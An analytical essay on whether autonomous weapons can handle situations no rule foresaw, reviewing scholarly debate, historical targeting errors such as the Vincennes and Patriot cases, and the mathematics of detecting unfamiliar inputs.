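Much of the criticism targets a design that the roboticist Ronald Arkin published in 2009 in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. Arkin began from the fact that soldiers break the law. He cited a US Army mental health survey of troops returning from Iraq, in which some expressed permissive attitudes to abuse and torture. He argued that a robot would feel no anger or fear, and that its makers could program it to take fewer risks with civilian lives. He wanted a machine that followed the law more consistently than people do, even if it was not perfect.

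Klincewicz (2015) describes the design in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*. Programmers turn the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement into constraints. Separate parts of the software supply evidence about matters such as civilians, possible collateral damage and proportionality. A component that Arkin called the ethical governor compares this evidence with a long if-then statement. The weapon may fire if the evidence meets every condition, but a violated constraint can stop the process at any point. A second component, the responsibility advisor, tells the people in charge what they are authorising and makes them accept responsibility for it before the mission.

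In one of Arkin's demonstrations, an unmanned aircraft finds an enemy convoy inside an area where it has permission to attack. A hospital is a short distance to the west, an apartment building is to the north and a lone taxi is to the south. The governor checks the constraints, including one that obliges the aircraft to engage enemy convoys, and assesses whether an attack is permissible.

Now suppose that the convoy is driving towards the other side's lines with its gun turrets turned backwards, because the crews want to surrender. It is still an enemy convoy inside the area, and the hospital is no closer. Unless somebody wrote a condition about turrets, the governor would not stop the attack. The programmers could add that condition, but the next crews might be in trucks, which have no turrets, and signal surrender by tying bedsheets to the doors. A general condition such as "the crews intend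 to surrender" would cover both convoys, but another part of the software would still have to do the hard part, which is working out what the crews intend.

Klincewicz similarly objects that the original demonstration assumes that the aircraft can discriminate and identify the objects around it, and that the governor can determine which consequences matter. Arkin himself listed assessing military necessity in the field and accurately recognising targets in the fog of war among the abilities that engineers were unlikely to achieve soon.

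### Dennett's three robots

Klincewicz argues that the governor cannot work without a solution to the frame problem, the difficulty of working out what is relevant to an action without checking everything. Logicians use the same name for a narrower puzzle about how to state what an action leaves unchanged. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the broader problem "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Klincewicz explains it with a 1984 story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

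A robot called R1 has to fetch a battery from a room that also contains a bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. The bomb is on the wagon too, and it explodes. R1 is programmed with the fact that pulling the wagon will move the battery, but it does not work out that the bomb will move too.

The engineers build a second robot, R1D1, which deduces the side effects of an action before it acts. It deduces that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls, and that the wagon's wheels will make more turns than the wagon has wheels. Both deductions are true but useless, and the bomb explodes before R1D1 works out what pulling the wagon out will do to the bomb.

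So the engineers give a third robot, R2D1, the ability to separate relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. It marks the irrelevant consequences one by one, but there are far too many, and the bomb explodes again. The robot has to consider each consequence before discarding it, so sorting takes as long as the deduction it was supposed to shorten.

A faster computer would not help much. Suppose a scene contains 30 facts, each of which an action might or might not change. That makes just over a billion possible outcomes. A robot that checked a thousand per second would need about twelve days to check them all, and each extra fact would double the time.

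Klincewicz applies this to weapons. He argues that a weapon that acts without working out the consequences is as rash as R1 and will harm civilians, while one that tries to work out all of them will sit idle like the other two robots. He concludes that neither can act ethically.

Some of these failures are worse than others, however. If a weapon sits idle, its own side may lose a battle, or troops who were relying on it may die, but the weapon does not kill a bystander. Engineers could also program R1D1 to abandon its task after two seconds. That would not solve the frame problem, and the battery would still be in the room, but giving up would be acceptable more often for a weapon over a city than for a robot whose only job is to rescue a battery.

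### Where the facts come from

Dennett gives his robots software that already contains a symbol for the wagon, and the symbol refers to the right object. Klincewicz treats the need for such symbols as a separate problem, which he calls the representation problem. A weapon must be able to represent facts before it can reason about which ones matter.

Suppose the governor contains the condition "no civilians within 100 metres". It can check this quickly once everyone nearby is labelled as a civilian or a fighter. If the labels are wrong, the governor can permit a wrongful attack even when its reasoning is perfect. Soldiers also struggle to tell civilians from fighters in a town where militants dress as civilians.

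Klincewicz does not conclude that machines will never manage any of this. He assumes for the sake of argument that engineers will find at least an approximate solution to both problems, then argues that the software will be enormously complex. More complex programs have more bugs, which give hackers a way in. An army could protect the weapon by cutting off all communication with it, but Klincewicz thinks such a weapon would be useful only where conditions are fairly stable and predictable, such as a desert or the open sea. The Molniya, however, flew over a city without an antenna, which would have made it very hard to hijack in flight.

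### Rules that people have to interpret

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who spent twenty years at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, put a different objection to government experts in Geneva in 2016. She argued that soldiers and machines follow rules in different senses of the word. A machine's designers must specify unambiguously the conditions under which it should take each action. Military rules leave much of this open, because the people who write them assume that soldiers will judge whether a rule fits the situation. To do that, soldiers need situational awareness, an understanding of everything around them that bears on the action, including politics and culture as well as the enemy.

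On this view, the vagueness of a rule is useful. An order to let medical emergencies through a checkpoint works because soldiers can recognise an emergency that nobody described to them. If a list of permitted vehicles and signals replaced that order, it might not include the car with the towel.

Suchman's main example is the word "civilian". Additional Protocol I essentially defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant, and she argues that nobody can turn such a definition into a recognition algorithm. This is only partly convincing, because networks learned to recognise cats from photographs without anyone writing a usable definition of a cat in code. But cats can be recognised by their appearance, whereas being a civilian depends on what a person is doing and for whom, which a photograph may not show. Even a million training images of the boy with his father's rifle might not show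 why he was carrying it.

She anticipates the reply that machines can learn, and answers that a learning algorithm still depends on data in a format someone specified in advance. For example, a drone with only a camera will miss a radio announcement that a ceasefire begins at noon. This is a real limit on what the drone can sense, but a pilot with a broken radio would miss the news too.

A more lasting part of Suchman's paper concerns testing. It distinguishes correctness from reliability, following David Parnas, a computer scientist who criticised the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. Software is correct if it does what its specification requires, but it is reliable only if the specification also suits the conditions in which people use the software. Simulated tests can establish correctness but never guarantee reliability, because the testers build the simulation from the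 same assumptions as the specification. For example, a governor that approved an attack on the surrendering convoy would have passed every test of correctness.

Suchman thought the alternative, repeated trials in realistic conditions, was impossible for complex lethal weapons. Armies at war may be less scrupulous about running such trials. The trial Kokhanovskyy described took place at the front, but there was no video link, so the makers could have learned very little from it about whom the drones had killed or why.

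In *LAWS and the Law* (2024), Kevin Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy at West Point, identifies three difficulties for any machine that is supposed to follow the laws of war.

Laws of war vary in how precisely they specify what to do. They range from exact rules, similar to the computer instruction "if the value is 1, write 0", to general principles such as "treat people with respect", which applies to countless situations without describing any of them. Some laws forbid an action, while others permit or require one, so programmers can't use a single method to turn them all into code.

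The meaning of a law may also depend on a word that people understand differently. Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air. This rule can be very restrictive or require almost nothing, depending on how strictly people read "reasonable". Schieman compares the rule with telling his young son not to hit people. He probably means that the boy should never hit anyone who is not physically harming him, and he finds even that rule hard to state exactly.

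The difficulty most relevant to reframing is what he calls global reasoning. Laws rarely apply one at a time, and reading one alone may lead to misunderstanding. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously", which lawyers have generally read as a ban on assassination in wartime, though the word "assassination" does not appear. Laws can also conflict. The red cross and red crescent mark medical vehicles as protected, but rules of engagement in counter-insurgency campaigns have often let soldiers fire on unmarked civilian vehicles, including some that seemed to be helping the wounded. Fighters also used unmarked vehicles to recover weapons. Someone who sees a van stop beside a wounded man has to decide whether it is there to help him or to recover his rifle, because that determines which rule matters most.

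### Machines that learn what is relevant

Dennett's robots and Arkin's governor reason with symbols and explicit rules of inference. A neural network does a fixed number of calculations on each image instead of working through a list of consequences, so it may take a thirtieth of a second whether the street contains three people or three hundred. No one has to tell it which parts of the image matter, because training has strengthened the associations that led to correct answers. Klincewicz acknowledges that the frame problem may not affect such systems in the same way.

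A network like this will never freeze like R1D1, but it can still act as rashly as R1, because it keeps relying on whatever helped during training, even in settings where that is irrelevant. In the tank example, that may have been the mud around the tanks.

Klincewicz was more hopeful about hybrid systems, in which a fast network first sorts information by its relevance to the current goal and a slower, rule-based part then reasons about the rest. In 2015 he described these as undeveloped. In one note he said he had not explicitly considered solutions based on machine learning, and in another he set aside any general intelligence that could reprogram itself. Those limits were reasonable for a paper about weapons in the short term, but they mean that he did not examine the kind of system that has since made the most progress.

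Schieman takes learned systems more seriously and raises a strong objection to his own argument, that a weapon may not need to understand the law as long as its actions comply with it. Even without any representation of the law, a machine trained on lawful actions might spare civilians more often than soldiers do. Schieman admits some sympathy with this objection.

Schieman answers that nobody could be sure what such a machine had learned. The law forbids anyone to target civilians deliberately, whatever the advantage. A machine trained on examples might learn instead to avoid civilians other things being equal. The two rules produce the same behaviour until other things are not equal, for example when a very valuable target is at stake, and by then the weapon is in use. Schieman adds that learned systems cope well with cases that lie between their training examples but have struggled with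 cases outside them. He was writing about the systems of his time, and he warned that larger ones might gain new abilities sooner than anyone could reasonably expect. The frame problem cannot settle how far current models have done so, which has to be tested by experiment.

### Cummings's ladder

Cummings divides work between people and machines using four levels of human behaviour. The first three, skills, rules and knowledge, come from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, and she added expertise at the top. For a drone, skill means holding a steady course in gusty wind. Rules apply when satellite navigation fails and there is a procedure to follow. Knowledge is needed when no procedure fits and somebody has to work out what is happening. Expertise is the judgement experienced people use when time is short and much is uncertain. On her account, machines do best at the lower levels, and people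 become more necessary as uncertainty grows.

Reframing belongs on the upper two rungs of the ladder, which explains why a machine might fly well and still attack the wrong target. The ladder is less useful for predicting what machines will be able to do, because it sorts tasks by how uncertain they are, and what counts as uncertain depends partly on how capable the machine is. Recognising a vehicle in an ordinary photograph, for example, once required human judgement, but software now does it routinely.

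In her article in Technology and Society, Cummings argues that the limit may be temporary. She reports that image recognition failed on school buses, scooters and fire engines in unusual positions, such as on their sides, and points out that a battlefield is full of vehicles in unusual positions. She therefore concluded in 2019 that people should still identify moving or unexpected targets. But she thought it far too early to say that this would always be so, and argued that if autonomous weapons ever proved better than people at the task, armies would be obliged to use them. People also misidentify what they see. In 1994, American fighter pilots mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board.

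### Impossible, unreliable or unverifiable

Some specialists go further and say that machines will never make these judgements. *AI can never be given control over combat decisions, Lords told*, a Computer Weekly article, reports that several of them spoke in 2023 to a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament. Laura Nolan, a software engineer and member of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, said that designers have to script what a system should do in each context. She called it "absolutely impossible" for a machine to assess proportionality, because a weapon in the field cannot determine the strategic value of an attack. Taniel Yusef, a visiting researcher at Cambridge, described an algorithm that had mistaken a cat for a dog. When a committee member said he had recently made a similar mistake, she replied that he had not shot the animal.

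This evidence shows what informed critics believed in 2023, but a misidentified cat does not show what a system can recognise at the end of 2026. Nolan's point about strategic value is less dated because it does not depend on how capable the machine is. A drone without a communications link cannot learn that the bridge it is about to attack lost its strategic value an hour ago. But that supports only the claim that this weapon lacks the information, which is narrower than the claim that no machine could make the judgement. A commander could load an estimate of the bridge's value before launch, and it would remain valid until something changed.

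The claim that machines cannot reframe a problem even in principle fails. People can do it, and Schieman remarks of a related problem, following the law, that nature has solved it in people. To show that a machine never could, one would have to identify something that brains have and no machine could have, and neither the frame problem nor the vagueness of the law does that. Suchman comes closest to the claim, since she believes the problem is unsolvable. But she writes that her argument rests on evidence and not on principle, and a lack of progress up to 2016 cannot show that progress will never come.

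In practice, some autonomous weapons clearly cannot reframe a problem reliably, but for others the question is open. A drone that matches shapes to a short list of targets, as the Molniya did by the Ukrainian account, has no means of reframing what it sees. Unreliability is harder to show in a system that can describe a scene in its own terms and revise the description, and a paper about if-then rules cannot settle whether such a system is reliable.

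The strongest claim is that nobody can verify the ability beforehand. If a weapon makes no wrongful attacks in 1,000 simulated ones, the true rate of wrongful attacks could still be about 3 in 1,000, by the usual statistical standard of 95 per cent confidence. An army that launched 10,000 of these weapons might then see 30 wrongful attacks. That figure holds only if the real attacks resemble the simulated ones, and unforeseen situations are those that the testers did not think to simulate. In 2019 Cummings wrote that engineers did not know how to test learned systems for such errors, and she wanted strict certification before anyone used them in offensive weapons.

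An army can partly test how a weapon handles unforeseen situations. A separate team could invent strange situations and hide them from the developers, which would at least measure how the weapon copes with surprises that the team could imagine. Armies can't verify in advance how a recruit will handle the unforeseen either, but they still send recruits to war. Recruits differ from one another, though, and a soldier who wrongly fires on the car with the towel has made one mistake at one checkpoint. If an army puts the same software at a thousand checkpoints, any flaw that would cause that mistake is present at all of them from the start.

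## How people handle situations no rule foresaw

Critics who say that machines cannot reframe a problem usually mean that machines cannot do it as humans do. People can reframe problems, but it is much less clear how often soldiers succeed when they are tired, frightened and short of time. If they seldom do, a machine that never reframes a problem may not perform much worse than they do.

### A false alarm and a girl with goats

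On 26 September 1983 the Soviet Union's automated missile alert system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Soviet doctrine required the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, to report the attack to higher headquarters. He reported a malfunction instead, and he was right. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds.

Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) explains that Petrov thought a first strike of only five missiles made no sense and suspected an error in the new computer system. The procedure took neither point into account. The first drew on general knowledge about nuclear war, since a country that strikes first wants to destroy its enemy's missiles on the ground, and five or so warheads would not do that. The second drew on knowledge about the equipment. Together they led Petrov to consider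 whether the alarm was working instead of how to report an attack.

Suppose that only one real attack in 1,000 would begin with just five missiles, while half of all false alarms would show about five. Seeing five would then multiply the odds of a false alarm by 500. A programmer could easily put that calculation into software, but somebody would have to think of it first, and the people who wrote the Soviet procedure apparently had not.

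Nobody knows how headquarters would have responded to a report of an attack. One officer's good judgement also does not show what other officers would have done in the same position.

Scharre, now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, faced such a situation himself as a US Army Ranger in Afghanistan in 2004. His team had taken up a mountain position in the dark, and a farmer spotted them in the morning. According to Freethink, they expected fighters to attack. Instead, a girl of five or six came out of the village with two goats and walked in long, slow loops around the soldiers, watching them. She was carrying a radio, and the soldiers realised that she was scouting for the Taliban.

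Peter Burt (2018), reviewing Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, writes that the laws of war allowed the soldiers to shoot the girl, whatever her age, because she was taking part in hostilities. They moved away and regrouped somewhere safer. Scharre has said that when the team later discussed what to do if a similar situation arose, nobody raised the possibility of shooting the girl.

The law is less settled than Burt suggests. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) describes ICRC guidance that soldiers should use the least harmful means even against people they may lawfully attack. Important states and commentators have largely rejected this guidance, so a weapon that followed their reading of the law might have fired.

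The legal test depends on what a person is doing, but the soldiers also considered that she was a small child whom adults had presumably sent. They stopped treating her as the problem, because the danger was that the enemy knew where they were, and they could solve that by leaving. A programmer could add a rule against attacking small children, but these soldiers made their decision without one.

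People tell both stories because they ended well. There is no record of how many officers have relayed false alarms or how many soldiers have shot a child who was scouting, so the two cases show that people can depart from a procedure but not how often they do.

### Human error

In July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, by the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, cites an analysis that blames confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The captain believed the approaching aircraft was hostile. The crew considered more than once that it might be civilian, but this did not change his mind.

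The ship's computerised combat system, Aegis, correctly showed that the airliner was climbing, but the crew acted as if it were descending towards them. Heller lists this as a case of people trusting a machine too little, but the crew may have misread the display under stress without distrusting it.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made in August 2009 while leading a platoon of Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. The platoon had been fighting for twenty hours, and radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight.

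Agreement between three sources is weaker evidence if they influenced one another. If each were wrong one time in ten, and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong only one time in 1,000. But snipers who have heard that the enemy is close are more likely to believe they see one, and gunners who have heard the snipers are more likely still. If the later reports mostly repeat the first, the chance that all three are wrong could be close to one in ten. Ramos does not say that this happened, but it is a common way for honest witnesses to agree on something false.

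Ramos thinks that software which combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But by his own account, all the inputs he had supported the same conclusion, so the software would have needed other data to compare them with, such as the exact positions of his own men. He concludes that machines should inform decisions to kill in close ground combat but never make them, because a machine computes and does not judge. His story is odd support for that view, since his own judgement failed. It is better evidence that a person can meet a situation unlike the one he has in mind without any sign of the difference.

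### Trusting the machine

The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 24 March its software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a missile that homes in on radars. A separate system for identifying friendly aircraft should have prevented the attack, but it performed badly, as it had in many training exercises. The Patriot could not fire without a person's approval, but the operator accepted the classification and approved the launch, which killed the Tornado's crew. Scharre reports that an Army investigation later criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question".

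The Army then kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic launches. On 2 April one battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. To prepare, the operator switched the battery from standby to ready. But the battery was in automatic mode, so this amounted to an order to fire, which the operator either did not know or had forgotten. The Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators could not establish why it had headed for that aircraft.

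The Tornado's crew died because a machine made a mistake and the person assigned to catch it did not. Opponents of autonomous weapons can rightly count this as a machine error, and so can supporters who count it as evidence that human approval adds little. The second case is more complicated, because the operator misunderstood what the controls would do rather than trusting a particular classification. Both cases differ from the Vincennes, where better use of the machine's data might have saved the airliner.

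In all four failures, nobody corrected a wrong description of the situation in time. In two of them, a machine had supplied that description. Using an autonomous weapon would remove the operator who trusts the machine too much, but not the machine's classification error.

### The idealised soldier

Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with a soldier who does not exist. This soldier sees the world accurately, reasons well, keeps fear and anger out of decisions, and reliably does what he has decided to do. Heller sets against him several decades of psychological research, including these findings:

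- Operators of the Patriot system judged simulated aircraft differently depending on the order in which they received the same information. Misleading evidence did more damage when it came early.
- When researchers made police officers highly anxious, the officers' rate of wrong decisions about whether to shoot almost doubled, to nearly 20 per cent. They shot about one surrendering suspect in five.
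- Among Norwegian military cadets who had gone without sleep, 59 per cent were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants.
- Experienced naval officers who assessed the threat from approaching aircraft showed the same biases as trainees.

The last finding matters because better training is the obvious remedy for these biases. Heller reports that the US Army has looked for ways to correct them and found that most require time to stop and think, which soldiers in combat seldom have.

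Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, gives the example of two children who run towards a soldier with toy guns while their frightened mother chases them. It argues that a person would understand the scene and a machine would not. Heller accepts that some situations like this need human understanding, but he changes the example so that the boys are fifteen and the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has just seen a friend die. This soldier may well mistake the mother's fear for anger and shoot.

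The research gives reason to doubt that soldiers are good at reading ambiguous scenes, but it provides less evidence about situations that no rule foresaw. Most of the experiments measured fast recognition, such as whether a man was holding a gun or a tool, and the researchers knew the right answer in advance. No participant had to question whether the task made sense, as Petrov did. The evidence on confirmation bias is the most relevant to unforeseen situations, because a person who ignores contrary evidence will not look for a new description of what is happening.

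The people who program and launch autonomous weapons have biases too, but Heller argues that they make their decisions before the battle, when they are rested and have time to reason. This should reduce errors about things they can foresee, such as whether a weapon can tell a tank from a truck. But planners cannot use information that does not exist yet, such as a towel waving from a car window at a checkpoint, which even a frightened soldier there has a chance to see.

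### The reply from Schwarz and Renic

Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, accept that people in war are deeply flawed, but they object that Heller examines human failings closely and is too lenient about those of machines. They say he compares real soldiers with a weapon that may exist one day.

They trace one of his figures for machine recognition, an accuracy of 94.78 per cent, to a technology company's own material. They trace another, a certainty of nearly 95 per cent in detecting weapons, to a promotional video for a product that looks for concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels. Recognition software has improved since, so the exact figures no longer matter much. The objection to the method still holds, because a system can do very well on people walking through a hotel entrance and badly on people crawling through rubble.

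Schwarz and Renic want to judge weapons by their effects in use, including their effects on the people around them. They cite a report on Project Maven, an American system that suggests targets for human approval, in which one operator could sign off as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. An operator working at that pace can notice something strange but has hardly any time to do so.

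Schwarz and Renic make the stronger case on the evidence about machines, but they do much less to answer the evidence about people. They object that Heller applies a framework made for robots to human beings. That may be true, but an exhausted soldier may still fail to recognise a surrender.

Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that he never claimed machines would outperform humans everywhere. He would allow an autonomous weapon only in situations where it complies with the law at least as well as soldiers do, and the state that wants to use it would have to prove this. He expects weapons to meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but in close fighting in dense cities it might take decades or never happen.

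In Harvard National Security Journal's *Heller Symposium*, the legal scholar Marta Bo rejects the idea of "Humans vs. AWS" and raises the familiar objection that accuracy in tests may not carry over to new circumstances. Heller answers that the same is true of soldiers, and that a machine can train on many more situations because it never needs to eat or sleep.

Neither a soldier's training nor a drone's covers every situation, but soldiers can also draw on what they learned before they joined the army. They have heard drivers sound their horns in an emergency, and they have seen children play. Training a drone on a million more simulated tanks would not give it comparable knowledge, though training it on a much wider range of material might.

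### Comparing people and machines scenario by scenario

In *Beyond the Ban* (2022), Lena Trabucco and Heller proposed settling such arguments through research. For each principle of humanitarian law, researchers would list the mental tasks that a soldier or a machine must complete to comply. They would measure how well people and machines perform each task now, and estimate how much both could improve. They would then use the results to map the situations in which each is likely to do better.

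One example is a parked civilian truck loaded with building supplies. To avoid attacking it unlawfully, a soldier or a machine has to recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck and not a tank, that it is civilian, and that its load is not ammunition. A camera can help with the first three tasks, but not with the fourth if a tarpaulin covers the load.

In their other example, American soldiers in Afghanistan saw a group of people cutting grass where the enemy had attacked before. The soldiers saw no headscarves and concluded that the people were men. They mistook metal sickles for guns, decided that an attack was coming, and opened fire. The people were women and girls aged between six and seventeen, who had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass. The soldiers killed one and injured four.

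Trabucco and Heller think a machine might eventually do better here, because an earlier attack alone would not make it predict another, and carrying a gun would not make it more likely to identify other objects as guns. That is plausible for the sickles but less convincing for the headscarves, because a model trained to recognise Afghan women from photographs of women in headscarves could make the same mistake as the soldiers.

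The article presents no tests of its own. Trabucco and Heller wrote that systematic comparison was "completely absent" from the debate. Three years later, Bo objected that clear benchmarks for human decisions and statistics on human targeting errors were still lacking. Heller called this a legitimate concern and replied with laboratory studies and figures on how accurately soldiers shoot. There seems to be no published trial in which soldiers and autonomous weapons faced the same scenarios, though armies may have run such comparisons in secret.

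Even a well-run trial of this kind would give participants a list of tasks, and so would not test whether they can work out the tasks themselves, which is a large part of the difficulty in an unfamiliar situation. Researchers can list the tasks in the grass-cutting case because they know how it ended. Nobody would have written "consider that the women may be using their headscarves as sacks" beforehand.

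### The freedom not to fire

Shany and Shereshevsky oppose fully autonomous weapons even assuming these weapons follow the law better than people do. They point out that humanitarian law permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never obliges them to, so a soldier with an enemy in his sights may always decide not to shoot. An autonomous weapon that attacks whatever its rules allow would turn this permission into something like a command, and might always use all the force the law permits.

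During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target, but Orwell did not shoot, partly because a man holding up his trousers looked to him like a fellow creature rather than a fascist.

Shany and Shereshevsky emphasise choice, whereas other critics use such stories to argue that weapons need compassion. As long as a person decides, the target may still be spared, whether out of pity, principle or a whim. They regard this possibility as part of human dignity, both for the soldier, who is not just following a script, and for the target, who can still hope.

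Scharre's team fits the argument well. On Burt's reading of the law, they were allowed to shoot the girl, but none of them wanted to. The people who wrote the law used general terms and did not have this child in mind. Leaving soldiers free not to shoot is one way to correct a rule that covers a case it should not.

But the same freedom lets soldiers commit crimes. Heller points out that the number of civilians saved by compassion must be compared with the number soldiers killed on purpose. He cites a monitoring project that listed 20 places where armed groups or governments were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year, and concludes that soldiers are far more likely to carry out illegal orders than to refuse them. Mercy can also get people killed. In another wartime story, British soldiers at Anzio in 1944 scared off a German who was enjoying the spring weather instead of shooting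 him. Their sergeant was annoyed because the man's friends would now learn where the British trenches were.

Heller's count is lopsided because a soldier's decision not to fire, unlike a massacre, usually leaves no trace, so nobody knows how many such decisions there are. Many of the killings on the list were also government policy and had little to do with a soldier's choice in battle. A government that wants to kill civilians could program autonomous weapons to do so, and it might need only a few people to obey, far fewer than a massacre by soldiers requires. Heller suggests building in legal limits that no commander can override, but such a government would probably control the programmers as well. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, similarly warn that systematic killing without passion may produce more violence.

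Still, the risk that soldiers will commit crimes weakens the argument from choice. If freedom to choose were valuable in itself, a soldier's freedom to murder a prisoner would have some value, and surely it has none. The freedom worth protecting is the freedom to hold fire when the law would allow an attack. People could keep that freedom without soldiers doing the shooting if a weapon attacked only within its rules and an operator could cancel its attacks but not order any outside those rules. This would not work for a drone with no link to an operator.

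Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh their objection, although they do not say how large. They also concede that engineers might build a weapon that sometimes refrains from lawful attacks, as people do, which would weaken their argument. However, they see few signs that any state plans to develop one.

### What a fair comparison would measure

*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that nobody can directly compare a machine's reliability at a task with a person's, because reliability also depends on who is using the system and where. In the Patriot cases, for example, the software's classification misled the operator, who then approved the wrong target, so testing either one alone would have missed part of the failure. The sensible comparison is between an autonomous weapon together with the people who program, launch and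 supervise it, and soldiers with the weapons they would otherwise use.

An average error rate can hide how a weapon handles unusual situations. In Iraq, two of the Patriot's eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. But with 60 batteries in the field and 41,000 coalition sorties, the system had millions of opportunities to hit friendly aircraft and did so twice. The Patriot looks extremely safe by the second measure because nearly all of those opportunities were ordinary.

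In an invented example, soldiers make the wrong decision in 5 per cent of ordinary encounters and 25 per cent of unfamiliar ones. An autonomous weapon and its operators are wrong in 1 per cent of ordinary encounters but 75 per cent of unfamiliar ones. The errors in 1,000 encounters would be roughly as follows.

| Encounters | Errors by soldiers | Errors by the weapon and its operators |
|---|---|---|
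| 980 ordinary, 20 unfamiliar | 54 | 25 |
| 800 ordinary, 200 unfamiliar | 90 | 158 |

The weapon does better overall if fewer than about 7 per cent of encounters are unfamiliar. An army cannot know that share before a war, and the enemy will try to raise it. So testers should report results for unfamiliar cases separately instead of averaging them with the rest.

The experiment should also use cases that testers have kept from both the engineers and the soldiers, and record whether each case was new to both the soldier and the machine. A woman carrying grass in her headscarf may be new to a recruit from Ohio and to a recognition model, but not to a soldier who grew up nearby. The soldiers should be as tired, and the operators as busy, as they usually are, though no experiment can make anyone fear death as they would in battle. Testers would need to count attacks on the wrong people, missed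 lawful attacks, and losses on the soldiers' own side, because a machine can risk waiting for a better look when a soldier may not be able to. Some cases should resemble the one Ramos faced, in which all the inputs agreed but were wrong.

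## How software detects unfamiliar inputs

Defenders of autonomous weapons can argue that a weapon does not have to understand a new situation to detect that it is new. A weapon that detected this could at least stop relying on rules that may no longer apply. Ordinary recognition software does not flag inputs unlike its training data, known as out-of-distribution inputs, so engineers have built many separate detectors for them.

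### Why classifiers give confident answers

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. A neural network usually does this by computing a raw score for each class and turning the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the raw score for class i, and the sum runs over every class the network knows, so the probabilities always add up to 1. If a network knows only cars and trucks, and a photograph of a dog gets a raw score of 6 for "truck" and 1 for "car", softmax gives a probability of 99.3 per cent that the dog is a truck. Raw scores of −4 and −9 would give the same result, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. The network cannot give both classes a low probability, however little the dog resembles either.

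Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* why ordinary training does not teach a network to detect unfamiliar inputs. Learning to separate trucks from cars does not require a network to learn what separates both from dogs. If it has learned that trucks are longer than cars, it may classify a railway carriage as a truck with more confidence than it would any real truck.

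### Confidence and distance

Most detectors compute one number for each input and compare it with a threshold that engineers have set using familiar examples. The simplest number is the highest class probability. The detector raises an alarm if

max pᵢ < λ

where λ is the threshold. This assumes that the network will be less sure about things it has not seen, and with a threshold of 0.9 the dog would pass as a truck. Li and colleagues found errors in both directions. Photographs that showed several objects at once got low confidence although they came from the same collection as the training images. Images of stripes, which belonged to no class the network knew, got the same confidence as familiar images, so the detectors did about as well on them as a coin toss.

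Another approach measures how far an input lies from the training data. For a single reading, the usual measure is the z-score:

z = (x − μ) / σ

The z-score of a reading x is z = (x − μ)/σ, where μ is the mean of the familiar readings and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. Suppose engineers set a baseline for missile range with a mean of 50 km and a standard deviation of 2 km. A missile that flies 51 km has a z-score of 0.5, which is ordinary, while one that flies 60 km has a z-score of 5. If familiar ranges follow a bell curve, an alarm for anything more than 3 standard deviations from the mean would catch the 60 km missile and go off for only about one familiar missile in 370. But the z-score doesn't measure danger, so the 51 km missile would not set off the alarm even if the extra kilometre let it reach and destroy a jet.

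*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check to software that looks for the runway as an aircraft lands. The monitor measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values and number of edges, and raises an alarm if any of the four is unusually high or low compared with the training images. Such a check could detect fog or a failing camera, but it would probably miss an unfamiliar vehicle in good light, because the vehicle would hardly change the four measurements.

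Readings also tend to vary together, and separate z-scores ignore this. The Mahalanobis distance D takes it into account:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Now x is a list of readings, μ is the list of their means, and Σ is a table of how much each reading varies and how closely each pair varies together. With one reading, D is the size of the z-score. With two, D also depends on how the readings vary together. Suppose a system measures the length and width of vehicles, and the two have a correlation of 0.9 because long vehicles are usually wide. A vehicle that is 2 standard deviations longer and 2 wider than average has a distance of about 2.1. One that is 2 longer but 2 narrower has a distance of about 8.9, although neither its length nor its width is remarkable by itself.

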